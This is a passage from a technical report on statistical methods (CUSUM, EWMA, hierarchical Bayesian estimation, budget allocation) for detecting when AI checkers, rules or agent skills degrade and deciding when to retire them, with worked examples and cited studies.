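The single error in week 1 has no lasting effect, because the right verdicts after it bring the sum back to zero. From week 3 onward, the errors come too close together for the sum to return to zero. The chart also gives a rough date for the change. The sum was last at zero at the start of week 3, so the operator should look for a cause around then.

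A CUSUM works like a chain of Wald's tests with a lower limit of zero. Whenever one test ends in the checker's favor, another begins at zero, so a good history never builds up a negative score that later errors must first cancel. The standard approximations for a limit h follow from this and, like the estimates for Wald's test, divide by the average change in the score per verdict.

- Time between false alarms: (e^h − h − 1)/0.0725. For h = 4, this is about 685 verdicts, or 137 weeks.
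- Detection delay: (h + e^(−h) − 1)/0.0923. For h = 4, this is about 33 verdicts, or 6.5 weeks.

Both figures are approximate because the formulas ignore overshoot. An exact calculation that counts one wrong verdict as equal to five right ones gives about 205 weeks between false alarms and a delay of 7.4 weeks. By either calculation, the CUSUM has fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than Shewhart's weekly chart. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) note in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* that if the operator has specified both error rates correctly, no other detector with the same false alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay.

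### False alarms across twelve checkers

An operator with 12 checkers runs 12 charts, and a false alarm on any of them takes up someone's time. The table compares four rules, and its CUSUM figures come from the approximations above.

| Rule | Weeks between false alarms, one checker | Weeks between false alarms, all 12 | Weeks to catch a rise from 10% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong of 5 | 117 | 10 | 9.7 |
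| 4 wrong of 5 | 2,174 | 181 | 64 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 137 | 11 | 6.5 |
| CUSUM, limit 6.7 | 2,200 | 185 | 12 |

The CUSUM's advantage grows as the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. Reducing them to one every three and a half years across all 12 checkers adds 54 weeks to the weekly chart's delay but only about six to the CUSUM's.

How strict the limit should be depends on how often checkers actually degrade. If one of the 12 degrades every six months, a limit of 4 would give the operator about two false alarms for each real one. That is another reason to read a checker's wrong findings before retiring it.

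*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends controlling false alarms jointly when many monitors run at once. Some of the procedures it suggests limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This rate is close to what operators care about when they must investigate every alarm, and it matters more as the number of components rises from a dozen to the hundreds of rules in a system like Kleene.

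### EWMA

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is an average that gives more weight to recent verdicts. S. W. Roberts introduced it for control charts in 1959 and used simulations to show that it helps detect small shifts, according to Lucas and Saccucci, in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*. Writing X for the latest verdict (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and λ for its weight, the formula is

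new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λX

The average starts at the baseline. After many verdicts, its standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p) × λ/(2 − λ)). The operator raises an alarm when the average exceeds the baseline by a chosen multiple of this standard deviation.

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, cite a usual range for λ of 0.1 to 0.3 and use 0.2. With that weight on single verdicts and a 10% error rate, one wrong verdict raises the average from 10% to 28%, and a second in a row raises it to 42%, past the three-standard-deviation limit of 40%. With λ = 0.05 the limit is 24%, and reaching it from the baseline takes four wrong verdicts in a row, or more if there are right verdicts between them. The bell curve also fits these averages poorly, so Ross and colleagues used simulation to find the multiple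 of the standard deviation that gives the desired time between false alarms.

An EWMA is useful when the operators can't say in advance what error rate would count as bad, because its formula doesn't require one. It is also easier for a manager to interpret than a CUSUM. An EWMA of 18% estimates the current error rate, whereas a CUSUM of 2.9 means little without its limit. If the operators can specify a bad rate, as in the running example, the CUSUM is the better alarm, and they can plot the EWMA beside it.

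### A baseline from too few verdicts

The calculations so far treat the baseline as known. An operator who wants to detect a change from a checker's own normal error rate has to estimate that rate first, and four weeks of verdicts give a poor estimate. A checker with a true error rate of 10% has a 12% chance of getting none of its first 20 verdicts wrong and a 13% chance of getting four or more wrong. In the first case, an operator who takes the baseline as zero will set the limit at zero, so the first error will raise an alarm. In the second case, the estimated baseline is at least 20%, and a real decline may look normal.

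Ross, Tasoulis and Adams simulated streams of right-or-wrong outcomes to measure how much a baseline set too high delays detection. They set the charts to give a false alarm about every 500 observations. A CUSUM with the correct rates for before and after the change detected a rise from 10% to 30% after 19 observations on average. When both rates were set 10 percentage points too high, it took 71. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the same error increased the delay from 44 observations to 497, about as long as the wait for a false alarm, because the chart's baseline was already 20%.

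Their alternative needs no baseline. After each verdict, it splits the record at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, to test whether errors were more common after the split than before. It raises an alarm if the split with the strongest evidence of an increase passes a threshold, and the position of that split estimates when the change happened. When the change came after 300 observations, this method caught the rise from 10% to 30% in about 21 more, almost as fast as the correctly set CUSUM. When the change came after only 50, it took about 42. At five verdicts a week, collecting 50 takes ten weeks and collecting 300 takes more than a year. The method is therefore a good substitute when the baseline is doubtful, but it will be slow on a new component.

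No method works well with very few verdicts. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, studied ratings on Bitcoin-OTC, a market where traders rate one another and the median trader has two ratings. Butt added simulated fraudsters to the real network and calculated the best score that any detector could reach from one trader's ratings alone. On the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, this ceiling was 0.451 for one strategic form of fraud. A CUSUM on positive and negative ratings reached 95% of the ceiling, so a better chart could have added very little, and any larger gain would have required information from outside the trader's record.

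### Error rates near zero

Shewhart's chart gives too many false alarms for components that are almost never wrong. With a baseline error rate of 1% and five verdicts a week, the upper limit is 14%, but a single error brings that week's rate to 20%. Every error therefore raises an alarm, and a healthy component makes at least one error in about 5% of weeks.

The remedy is to count the verdicts between errors. A healthy checker with a 1% error rate averages 100 verdicts between errors. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when an error comes within five verdicts of the previous one. The healthy checker will trigger a false alarm about once in eight years. If its error rate rises to 10%, the alarm will come after about 34 verdicts, or seven weeks.

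The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) applies the same idea to predictive models. As Khan and Sadaoui (2026) describe it in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, the method tracks the average distance between errors plus two standard deviations, and compares this sum with its highest value so far. It gives a warning when the sum falls below 95% of that peak and signals a change below 90%. They judge it better than its predecessor at catching gradual change, but sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms. Sparse verdicts would make both problems worse. A checker with a 10% error rate and five verdicts a week produces only about 26 distances a year, and their average could easily fall by a tenth by chance.

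### Changes smaller or slower than expected

A CUSUM responds best to the change it was designed for. In the running example, the sum tends to rise only when the error rate is above 16.6%. If a checker's error rate goes from 10% to 15% and stays there, an alarm takes about 27 weeks by the standard approximation, and only a chance run of errors pushes the sum to the limit. Gradual decline causes a similar delay. If the error rate climbs by one percentage point a month, the sum does not tend to rise until the seventh month. An operator who wants to catch smaller changes can design the chart for a rise to 15%, but it will then react more slowly to large ones.

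Even so, a CUSUM detects slow decline better than methods that use only the most recent data. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses one to monitor single runs of an agent for this reason. During slow drift, each step remains predictable from the steps just before it, so a statistic based only on recent steps never crosses its limit, while a CUSUM adds up the small shifts.

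Many agent systems that store solutions for reuse already contain a badly tuned control chart, a score that gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a score, if its credit is capped, is a CUSUM designed for one particular change, in which a stale solution is wrong as often as a fresh one was right. For a solution with a 5% failure rate, that means a rise to 95%. If the rate rises only to 25%, successes still outnumber failures, so the score tends to rise even though the solution has degraded. To detect that change, one failure should count as much as about seven successes. With these weights, and false retirements about 160,000 uses apart, detection takes 41 uses, nearly six times faster than with equal weights.

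Without a cap on the score, credit from old successes also delays retirement. Zhou and colleagues edited the facts behind an agent's stored answers and compared rules for retiring the 156 answers that became stale. Two uncapped counters, modelled on the agent-memory systems ExpeL and ACE, left about half of the stale answers in service at the end, while a CUSUM with likelihood weights left 2%. The size of this gap may not carry over to sparse human review, because an exact automatic check supplied the verdicts and each answer could be used thousands of times. The reason for the gap does carry over, because a checker's past successes are weak evidence that it works today.

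### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline goes out of date if normal behavior changes. A moving baseline, which the operator recalculates from recent data, stays current but may come to include the decline it should reveal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two in simulations of five agents that shared answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance.

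With a baseline fixed on an early period, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A baseline taken from the latest 200 steps moved with the agents and avoided most of these alarms. However, a moving baseline could also follow a harmful decline that was slow enough, so the chart would miss it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitoring method faces this trade-off between false alarms and missed declines.

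Their chart tracks how similar the agents' responses are over time and uses no human verdicts, so it reacts to improvement and decline alike. An error-rate chart with only an upper limit doesn't raise an alarm when a component learns to make fewer mistakes, which removes much of the objection to a fixed baseline. The main remaining problem is that the error rate can rise for legitimate reasons, such as a move to harder cases.

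A moving baseline is more dangerous when verdicts are few. Suppose the operator computes the baseline from a checker's last 40 verdicts, and the checker's error rate rises to 25% and stays there. After eight weeks, all 40 verdicts come from after the rise, so the baseline is also about 25%. Even with a correct baseline, a CUSUM takes about seven weeks on average to detect this rise, so with a moving one the operator could easily miss it. It is safer to keep the baseline fixed and reset it only after a known change, such as a model update.

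### Charts for components that state a probability

Some components attach a probability to each finding, for example an 80% chance that a bug is real. These probabilities are calibrated if findings given an 80% chance turn out to be right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) presents a CUSUM that raises an alarm when a model loses calibration. It needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

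After each case, the chart compares how likely the outcome was under the stated probability and under an altered one, obtained by raising the odds to a power γ and multiplying them by a factor δ. If γ is 1, the increments match those of the difficulty-adjusted test in the previous section, with δ in place of F. A γ below 1 represents a model whose stated probabilities are too extreme. Because the stated probabilities vary from case to case, the method recalculates the alarm limit by simulation at each step to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

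Franck and colleagues tested the chart on a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in small photographs. They trained the network without any pictures of birds or planes, then used another 2,500 pictures to adjust its probabilities. The chart raised no alarm during the next 3,500 pictures. From picture 3,501 onward, half the pictures showed birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at picture 3,533. For a second network, trained on every type of picture, it raised no alarm in 7,500 pictures.

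At five verdicts a week, those 33 pictures would take nearly seven weeks. Detection was also easy in this test because the new types arrived all at once and in large numbers. Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay when new types appear only now and then.

They also tried four charts designed for different kinds of miscalibration. The charts for events that were more common than predicted and for probabilities that were too extreme caught the change, but the two for the opposite errors missed it. An operator who doesn't know how a component will fail would therefore need to run several charts, which increases the number of false alarms. After an alarm, Franck and colleagues advise finding the cause before readjusting the probabilities, since it may be a new version of the model or a type of case missing from its training.

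## Theory: estimating many components' error rates together

Sequential tests and control charts use only the verdicts on the checker being assessed. Eight verdicts are weak evidence about one checker, but the operator also has verdicts on the other eleven, which indicate what error rates are usual. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The analyst expresses their knowledge of an error rate as a probability distribution and updates it as verdicts arrive.

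Raw error rates are least reliable for components with few verdicts. If the true rate is 10%, the observed rate is typically off by about 11 percentage points after 8 verdicts, but by only about 3 after 80. The components ranked best and worst therefore tend to be those with little data. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found a pattern consistent with this in the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts, after a national newspaper had singled out hospitals with extreme rates.

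### A prior as imagined earlier verdicts

In the beta-binomial model, each verdict on a checker is wrong with the same unknown probability p, so the number of wrong verdicts follows a binomial distribution. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b) and with mean a/(a + b), describes the analyst's uncertainty about p. This distribution is called the prior before any verdicts are seen and the posterior afterward.

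The numbers a and b act as counts of imagined earlier verdicts, a wrong and b right. The height of the Beta curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Each wrong verdict multiplies this expression by p and each right one multiplies it by 1 − p, so after W wrong and R right verdicts, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + W, b + R).

For the running example, Beta(2, 18) is a reasonable prior. It is equivalent to having already seen 20 verdicts with 2 wrong.

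| Verdicts | Raw error rate | Distribution | Mean | Chance that the true rate exceeds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 3% |
| 3 wrong of 8 | 37.5% | Beta(5, 23) | 18% | 16% |
| 30 wrong of 80 | 37.5% | Beta(32, 68) | 32% | 94% |

The same raw rate leads to very different conclusions about the two checkers. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean. With n real verdicts and S imagined ones, the raw rate has weight n/(n + S), which is 29% for the first checker and 80% for the second. Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean shrinkage.

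### Learning the prior from all twelve checkers

An operator who picks the prior by hand can influence the result. A hierarchical model instead estimates the prior from the verdicts on all the components, assuming that their true error rates come from one shared distribution.

Suppose that after four weeks, with 20 verdicts each, the 12 checkers have 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 6 wrong. The average is 2 in 20, which puts the prior mean at 10%. The spread of the counts determines how many imagined verdicts the prior is worth. If every checker had a true rate of exactly 10%, chance alone would give the counts a variance of 20 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 1.8. Their actual variance is 3.45, or 1.92 times as much. In the beta-binomial model, real differences between checkers multiply the chance variance by

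1 + (n − 1)/(S + 1)

Setting this to 1.92 with n = 20 gives an S of about 20, so the prior is Beta(2, 18). If the counts had varied no more than chance predicts, S would have been infinite and every checker would have received the same estimate of 10%. If they had varied much more, S would have been small and each checker's estimate would have been close to its raw rate.

With 20 real and 20 imagined verdicts per checker, each estimate falls halfway between the checker's raw error rate and 10%. The three checkers without errors get an estimate of 5%. The worst checker has a raw rate of 30% and an estimate of 20%, with a 21% chance that its true rate exceeds 25%.

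Yet six wrong verdicts in 20 are enough to fail a checker under the SPRT. The SPRT compares only two error rates, 10% and 25%, and this result is 19 times as probable at 25%. The hierarchical model also allows for rates in between, which are far more common under this prior than rates above 25%.

Twelve checkers are too few to estimate a prior precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the variance of the counts allows for a prior worth anywhere from about three verdicts to an unlimited number. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that ignores this uncertainty by using only the single best estimate of the prior. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model treats the prior's mean and strength as unknown too, and averages over their plausible values.

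### The retirement threshold

Hospital regulators faced a similar decision. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (1997) recommended hierarchical models because they give the probability that a hospital's true death rate exceeded a limit, such as 3.33% for heart surgery. Turning such a probability into a decision takes two costs. Let K be the cost of keeping a bad checker until the next review, and R the cost of going without a good one for the same time. If q is the probability that the checker is bad, keeping it has an expected loss of qK and retiring it has an expected loss of (1 − q)R. Retirement is better when

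qK > (1 − q)R, or q > R/(K + R)

The table shows this rule applied to the two checkers with a raw rate of 37.5%. A true rate above 25% counts as bad, and any other counts as good.

| Relative cost of the two mistakes | Retire if q exceeds | 3 wrong of 8 (q = 16%) | 30 wrong of 80 (q = 94%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a bad checker costs 9 times as much | 10% | Retire | Retire |
| Equal | 50% | Keep | Retire |
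| Retiring a good checker costs 3 times as much | 75% | Keep | Retire |
| Retiring a good checker costs 24 times as much | 96% | Keep | Keep |

If operators can easily restore a retired checker, R is small and they can act on weaker evidence.

This rule treats error rates of 26% and 60% alike. A finer version weighs the harm c of a wrong finding against the benefit b of a right one, and keeps a checker while its error rate is below b/(b + c). The expected net benefit is then linear in the error rate, so the operator only needs the posterior mean. The 25% limit in the running example implies that a wrong finding does three times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of remarks about code style, but hardly of security holes, so each type of checker should have its own limit.

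### When more verdicts are worth buying

Extra verdicts have value only if they could change the decision. If the threshold is 75%, the checker with 3 wrong of 8 would reach a q of only 74% even if all five of next week's verdicts came back wrong. The operator would keep the checker whatever the result, so those five verdicts have no value by themselves.

Suppose that either mistake wastes a total of 100 hours across all the developers who use the agent, and that an expert needs five minutes for a verdict. The threshold is then 50%. To value a batch of verdicts, the operator takes each result that would lead to retirement, multiplies its probability by the expected hours saved by retiring the component, and adds up the products.

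| Extra verdicts | Wrong ones needed to change the decision | Chance of that happening | Average hours saved | Expert hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 5.3% | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The batch of 20 is worth reviewing but the batch of 5 is not, so an operator who considers only one week at a time may stop reviewing too early. Keeping the checker now has an expected loss of 16 hours, so no number of verdicts can save more than that.

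### Dividing a fixed review budget

The operators need not divide their 60 weekly verdicts evenly, at five per checker. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) studies how to divide a fixed number of observations among several sources to sort them into those above and below a threshold τ. Mistakes about sources within a margin ε of the threshold are not counted. With τ at 17.5% and ε at 7.5 percentage points, that margin covers the range from 10% to 25%, where the operators in the example accept either decision.

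Their rule, called APT, gives the next verdict to the checker with the lowest score on this formula, where n is its number of verdicts so far:

√n × (|observed error rate − τ| + ε)

| Checker | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 20 | 20% | 0.45 |
| B | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.56 |
| C | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0.67 |
| D | 9 of 20 | 45% | 1.57 |

Checker A comes first because its rate is close to the threshold. If the rate stays at 20%, A gets 12 more verdicts before B's turn. Locatelli and colleagues proved that the chance of a sorting mistake falls exponentially as the budget grows, and that no other rule can make it fall faster by more than a constant factor. Operators can also stop at any point and don't need to set the budget in advance.

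A near-optimal division gives each checker verdicts in proportion to 1/(|p − τ| + ε)², where p is its true error rate. Suppose ten healthy checkers have a rate of 10%, a borderline one has 20% and a clearly bad one has 40%. Of the 60 weekly verdicts, the borderline checker would get 10.8, the bad one 1.2, and each healthy one 4.8. Compared with an equal split of 5 each, evidence about the borderline checker would build up about twice as fast, and the healthy ones would get almost as many verdicts.

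For this use, the rule needs a cap and a guaranteed minimum on the number of verdicts each checker gets. The cap would save effort, because the rule assigns the most verdicts to checkers with error rates near 17.5%, where the operators would accept either decision. The minimum would limit how long a checker could be broken before anyone notices. The rule assumes that error rates stay constant, so a checker with an excellent record would get very few verdicts. At two a week, for instance, the 33 verdicts that a CUSUM needs on average would take four months to arrive.

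Reviewers can also save effort by stopping once a component's estimated error rate is precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this approach to tests of language models. The software fits a hierarchical Bayesian model and stops mainly when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability under the model, is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of 5 percentage points, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials in nine experiments of about 2,000 trials each. The scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average. When the measured success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider, so that rare successes have more trials in which to appear. Similar caution is needed when reviewing a good checker, because its errors are also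 rare.

Estimating a single checker's error rate this precisely is impractical. At a 10% error rate, an interval that narrow requires roughly 680 verdicts, or two and a half years at five a week. Deciding whether to retire a checker doesn't require that precision, since a much wider interval can show that it is wrong far too often.

### How shrinkage can hide a bad component

Suppose one checker has a true error rate of 40%, and the operator retires any checker whose q exceeds 50%. With the prior Beta(2, 18) and 20 verdicts, a checker needs at least nine errors to be retired. The bad checker has fewer than nine in 60% of cases, and so stays in service. The SPRT's limit of six would miss it only 13% of the time, but would also cause more false alarms. A healthy checker has a 1.1% chance of making six or more errors in 20 verdicts, and a less than 0.01% chance of making nine or more.

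Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals of known quality and found the same trade-off. OR Manager (2016), a trade publication, reported their figures for hospitals with few cases. Hierarchical models missed 90.6% of the low-quality hospitals, compared with 65.3% for models that did not pool information. But only 5.3% of the hospitals that hierarchical models labelled low-quality were actually average, compared with 38.9% for the other models. When hospitals had very many cases, both types of model reliably identified the very poor ones. Glance and colleagues suggest that hierarchical models may be better if wrongly labelling an average hospital does more harm than missing a bad one. Operators who think a bad checker is worse than no checker should therefore lower the retirement threshold.

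The prior can also allow for broken components. Suppose 95% of checkers have error rates that follow Beta(2, 18), and the other 5% are broken, with error rates that follow Beta(8, 12) and average 40%. A broken checker is about five times as likely as a normal one to give three wrong verdicts in eight, so seeing that result raises the chance that a checker is broken from 5% to 21%. The chance that its error rate exceeds 25% becomes 32%, twice the figure from the Beta(2, 18) prior alone.

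*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to AI test results. The data covered 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), with 80 attempts at each task. Using only five attempts per task, the paper estimated quantities such as the probability that a system succeeds 60 times in a row.

| Tasks | Average error with raw rates | Average error with Beta mixtures |
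|---|---|---|
| 3,600 science questions | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 30 competition problems | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 30 to 53 competition problems | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |

The improvement was largest on the biggest set of tasks, although the models and the difficulty also differed between sets. On one set of 30 problems, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and a set of 12 checkers gives even less information about the shared distribution. A single Beta distribution was enough in every fit to the science questions with five attempts. The main benefit came from predicting long runs of attempts from short ones. Direct counting was more accurate when the researchers had observed as many attempts as the estimated quantity involved. The gain is therefore likely to be smaller than these figures suggest for an operator who wants a plain error rate.

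### How much the choice of prior matters

The chance that the true rate exceeds 25% depends heavily on the prior after eight verdicts, and much less after 80.

| Prior | Imagined verdicts | 3 wrong of 8 | 30 wrong of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 83% | 99% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 35% | 98% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 20 | 16% | 94% |
| Beta(4, 36) | 40 | 3% | 79% |

With equal costs, the operator retires the second checker under all four priors. Whether the operator retires the first checker depends on the prior. Its eight verdicts cannot show which prior is right, but the other checkers' verdicts can help.

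In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a weak prior, worth two observations. They built it for a competition to predict whether AI systems would succeed on test items, given at most 31 known outcomes for the same system and benchmark. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Across 79 public system-benchmark pairs, the error fell from 0.253 with no known outcomes to 0.174 with 31, when the prior had only 6% of the weight.

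Taking the prior means from 17.7 million public test responses brought no average benefit. Averaged over the different numbers of known outcomes, the error was 0.2003 with those means and 0.1996 with a prior mean of 50% for everything. A prior worth 32 observations did worse, at 0.229. These results support weak priors where success rates differ as widely as they do between AI benchmarks. Checkers built by one team for one code base may be more alike, which would justify a stronger prior if the spread of their counts supports it.

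Ergun and colleagues also give a formula for how quickly extra verdicts lose value. On average, one more verdict reduces the variance of the estimated rate by a fraction 1/(n + S + 1). With a Beta(2, 18) prior, that is 3.4% for the checker with 8 verdicts and 1% for the one with 80. A surprising verdict can still increase the variance.

### Components that should not share a prior

A shared prior is reasonable only if the operator has no reason, before seeing the verdicts, to expect some components to be worse than others. Hospital Compare, a US government service that published hospital ratings, used a model that violated this condition. The model estimated that the risk of dying after a heart attack was about average at small hospitals, because each had too few patients to move its estimate away from the national mean. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) calls this a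 mistake. No small hospital had enough data on its own to show that its rating was wrong, but their combined data showed a risk well above average.

The same check works for components with few verdicts, such as the rules in Kleene. The operator adds up the errors the model predicts for all rarely used rules and compares the total with the number of errors reviewers found. If reviewers found clearly more, rarely used rules need their own prior.

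Efron's *Simultaneous inference* (2008) shows that pooling groups can add significant results in one group and remove them in another. It compares brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain, while separate analyses of each half found 281 in the front and none in the back. Most of the 198 lay near a band where scores were generally high, and an analysis of that band alone found nothing unusual. Similarly, a checker for security holes may look poor compared with style checkers but normal compared with other security checkers.

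Splitting 12 checkers into three kinds leaves about four of each, too few to learn three separate priors. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) keeps all the groups in one model but shrinks each group's estimate toward a prediction based on what is known about that group. The weight on a group's own estimate is σ²/(σ² + d), where d is the variance of that estimate and σ² measures how much groups differ from their predictions. The model can also share more information between related groups than between unrelated ones.

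One study estimated the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 on 34 types of task, using a random tenth of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. The raw estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them toward a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the method also used earlier models' success rates on each question and the grouping of task types into benchmarks. Similarly, recording how difficult each code change was could improve the estimate of a checker's error rate more than shrinking it toward a common average alone.

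The other test used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups, with about 108 ratings sampled from each. A smoothing model that used an AI judge's scores and details of the conversations reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. It also halved the width of the intervals where the raw estimates were least precise.

These gains depend on random sampling. Kawano and colleagues also drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. Estimates of the average rating from these samples stayed biased however large the samples were, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

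### The frequentist reply

Frequentist statistics treats a checker's error rate as fixed and judges a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions. From this viewpoint, a posterior probability of 16% is only as reliable as the prior behind it. Any guarantee holds on average over checkers drawn from that prior, and the method can do badly on an exception, such as the checker with a 40% error rate. The SPRT, by contrast, limits the chance of clearing a checker with a 25% error rate, regardless of the other eleven. Bayesians answer that an operator of 12 checkers wants the lowest total loss across all of them, and a well-chosen prior reduces that total even though it makes some individual estimates worse.

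In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) chose frequentist methods for evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations. Arawjo grants that Bayesian methods suit small samples and that their probabilities are closer to what people think a confidence interval means, but decided against them mostly because users find priors hard to construct, many of the methods need heavy computation, and much of the intended audience expects frequentist results. Some of the Bayesian intervals were also wider than necessary in simulations. The package still uses a Bayesian interval for some comparisons of ratings because it performed well.

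For a single error rate, Arawjo's simulations with 15 to 100 observations favored the Wilson interval, a standard formula that stays accurate in small samples. For 30 wrong verdicts in 80, the interval runs from 28% to 48%. All of it is above 25%, which agrees with the Bayesian probability of 94%. For 3 wrong in 8, evalstats reports nothing, because it requires at least 15 observations. At five verdicts a week, a new checker gets its first interval after three weeks. Until then, an operator can decide only from a prior or by reading the wrong findings.

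### Error rates that change

None of these 2026 studies tested whether its method detects a change over time. Tironi and colleagues and Ergun and colleagues worked with fixed systems, Kawano and colleagues held the whole set of cases fixed, and Arawjo's simulations compared conditions at one point in time. Pilditch's software requires that the order of observations carries no information.

The beta-binomial model also ignores the order of verdicts, so a long healthy record hides a later decline, as it does in the betting test. If a checker gets 10 of its first 100 verdicts wrong and then 5 of the next 20, its observed error rate has risen from 10% to 25%. With the prior Beta(2, 18), however, the model's estimate is only 12%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 25% is less than 0.1%. A shift that affects all the components at once is even harder to detect, because the prior learned from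 them moves as well.

A control chart can add the missing information about timing. After an alarm, the operator can start a new count for that checker. The new count leaves out the verdicts that set off the alarm, because they were selected for containing an unusual run of errors. The prior should also reflect the alarm. If about one CUSUM alarm in three is real, as in the earlier example, the operator can give the broken group, whose error rate averages 40%, a prior weight of one third. If two of the next five verdicts are wrong, the chance that the checker is broken rises to 66%.

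## Controlled experiments: rules for retiring an agent's skills

A skill library is a collection of stored methods, and an agent takes a few of them for each task. In *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each skill has a name, a description, instructions, trigger conditions and a task category. A search step compares this information with the task and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. Only a few skills fit, so a weak one can take the place of a better one as well as mislead the agent.

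To decide whether to remove a skill, experimenters run the agent on the same tasks with and without it. The difference in success rate is the skill's gain, or marginal contribution. The success rate of the runs that use the skill is not enough to decide. A skill that helps on hard tasks may still have a low rate, and a useless one may have a high rate if it appears only on easy tasks or alongside a good skill.

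The experiments in this section score runs automatically. Simulated environments check whether the agent reached its goal, unit tests check its code, or a language model marks the work against a list of requirements. Human verdicts would be too slow. Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, takes about 770 runs. At the running example's 60 verdicts a week, that comparison alone would take 13 weeks. The speeds and thresholds below therefore don't apply to sparse human review, but the reasons some retirement rules remove the wrong skills still apply.

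### Two reasons for a gain of zero

*Beyond Gain* reports that Tingxu Han and colleagues tested 49 public skills for software engineering and found that 39 brought no gain. For 24 of these, the agent passed every task both with and without the skill, so it apparently didn't need the help. For the other 15, the agent failed some tasks and did equally badly with and without the skill, so those skills had not supplied the ability that the model lacked.

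*Beyond Gain* turns this distinction into three states. It scores each run by the share of requirements met, counting only those that test knowledge from the skill. The table shows the results for 844 skills with one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| State | Score without the skill | Score with the skill | Number of skills | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Below 0.4 | 0.7 or more | 198 | Keep |
| Internalized | 0.7 or more | 0.7 or more | 271 | Retire for this model |
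| Uncovered | Below 0.4 | Below 0.4 | 73 | Repair |

Another seven skills turned a high score into a low one, and 295 fell between the thresholds.

A rule that uses only the gain cannot distinguish an internalized skill from an uncovered one. Any measure that equals zero whenever the two scores are equal, such as their difference or the logarithm of their ratio, gives the same value to a skill with scores of 0 and 0 as to a skill with scores of 1 and 1. The rule must therefore retire both or keep both. If it retires both, it removes a skill whose ability the model lacks. If it keeps both, it never removes a skill that the model has internalized.

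This sets a lower bound on the rule's average loss. Let a be the share of skills whose two true scores are equal and below the mastery level, and b the share whose scores are equal and at or above it. If wrongly retiring a skill incurs a loss of R and wrongly keeping one incurs a loss of K, the average loss per skill is at least the smaller of aR and bK. More runs on the same tasks cannot lower this bound, because they only make the estimates of the two scores more precise.

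### How often a gain rule removes the wrong skills

To measure the size of the problem, the researchers drew 3,000 skills at random from a public collection and had a language model write a task for each. The task stated the goal but left out the knowledge in the skill. Discarding tasks that were too easy or impossible left 1,251 skills, which the researchers tested with four models. Qwen3.6-27B also graded all the runs.

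A model may score high without the skill because it already has the ability or because the task doesn't require that ability. The researchers therefore accepted a task only if the skill raised at least one other model's score by more than 0.1. This left the 844 skills in the table. Of the tasks on which the main model scored 0.8 or more without the skill, almost half failed this check.

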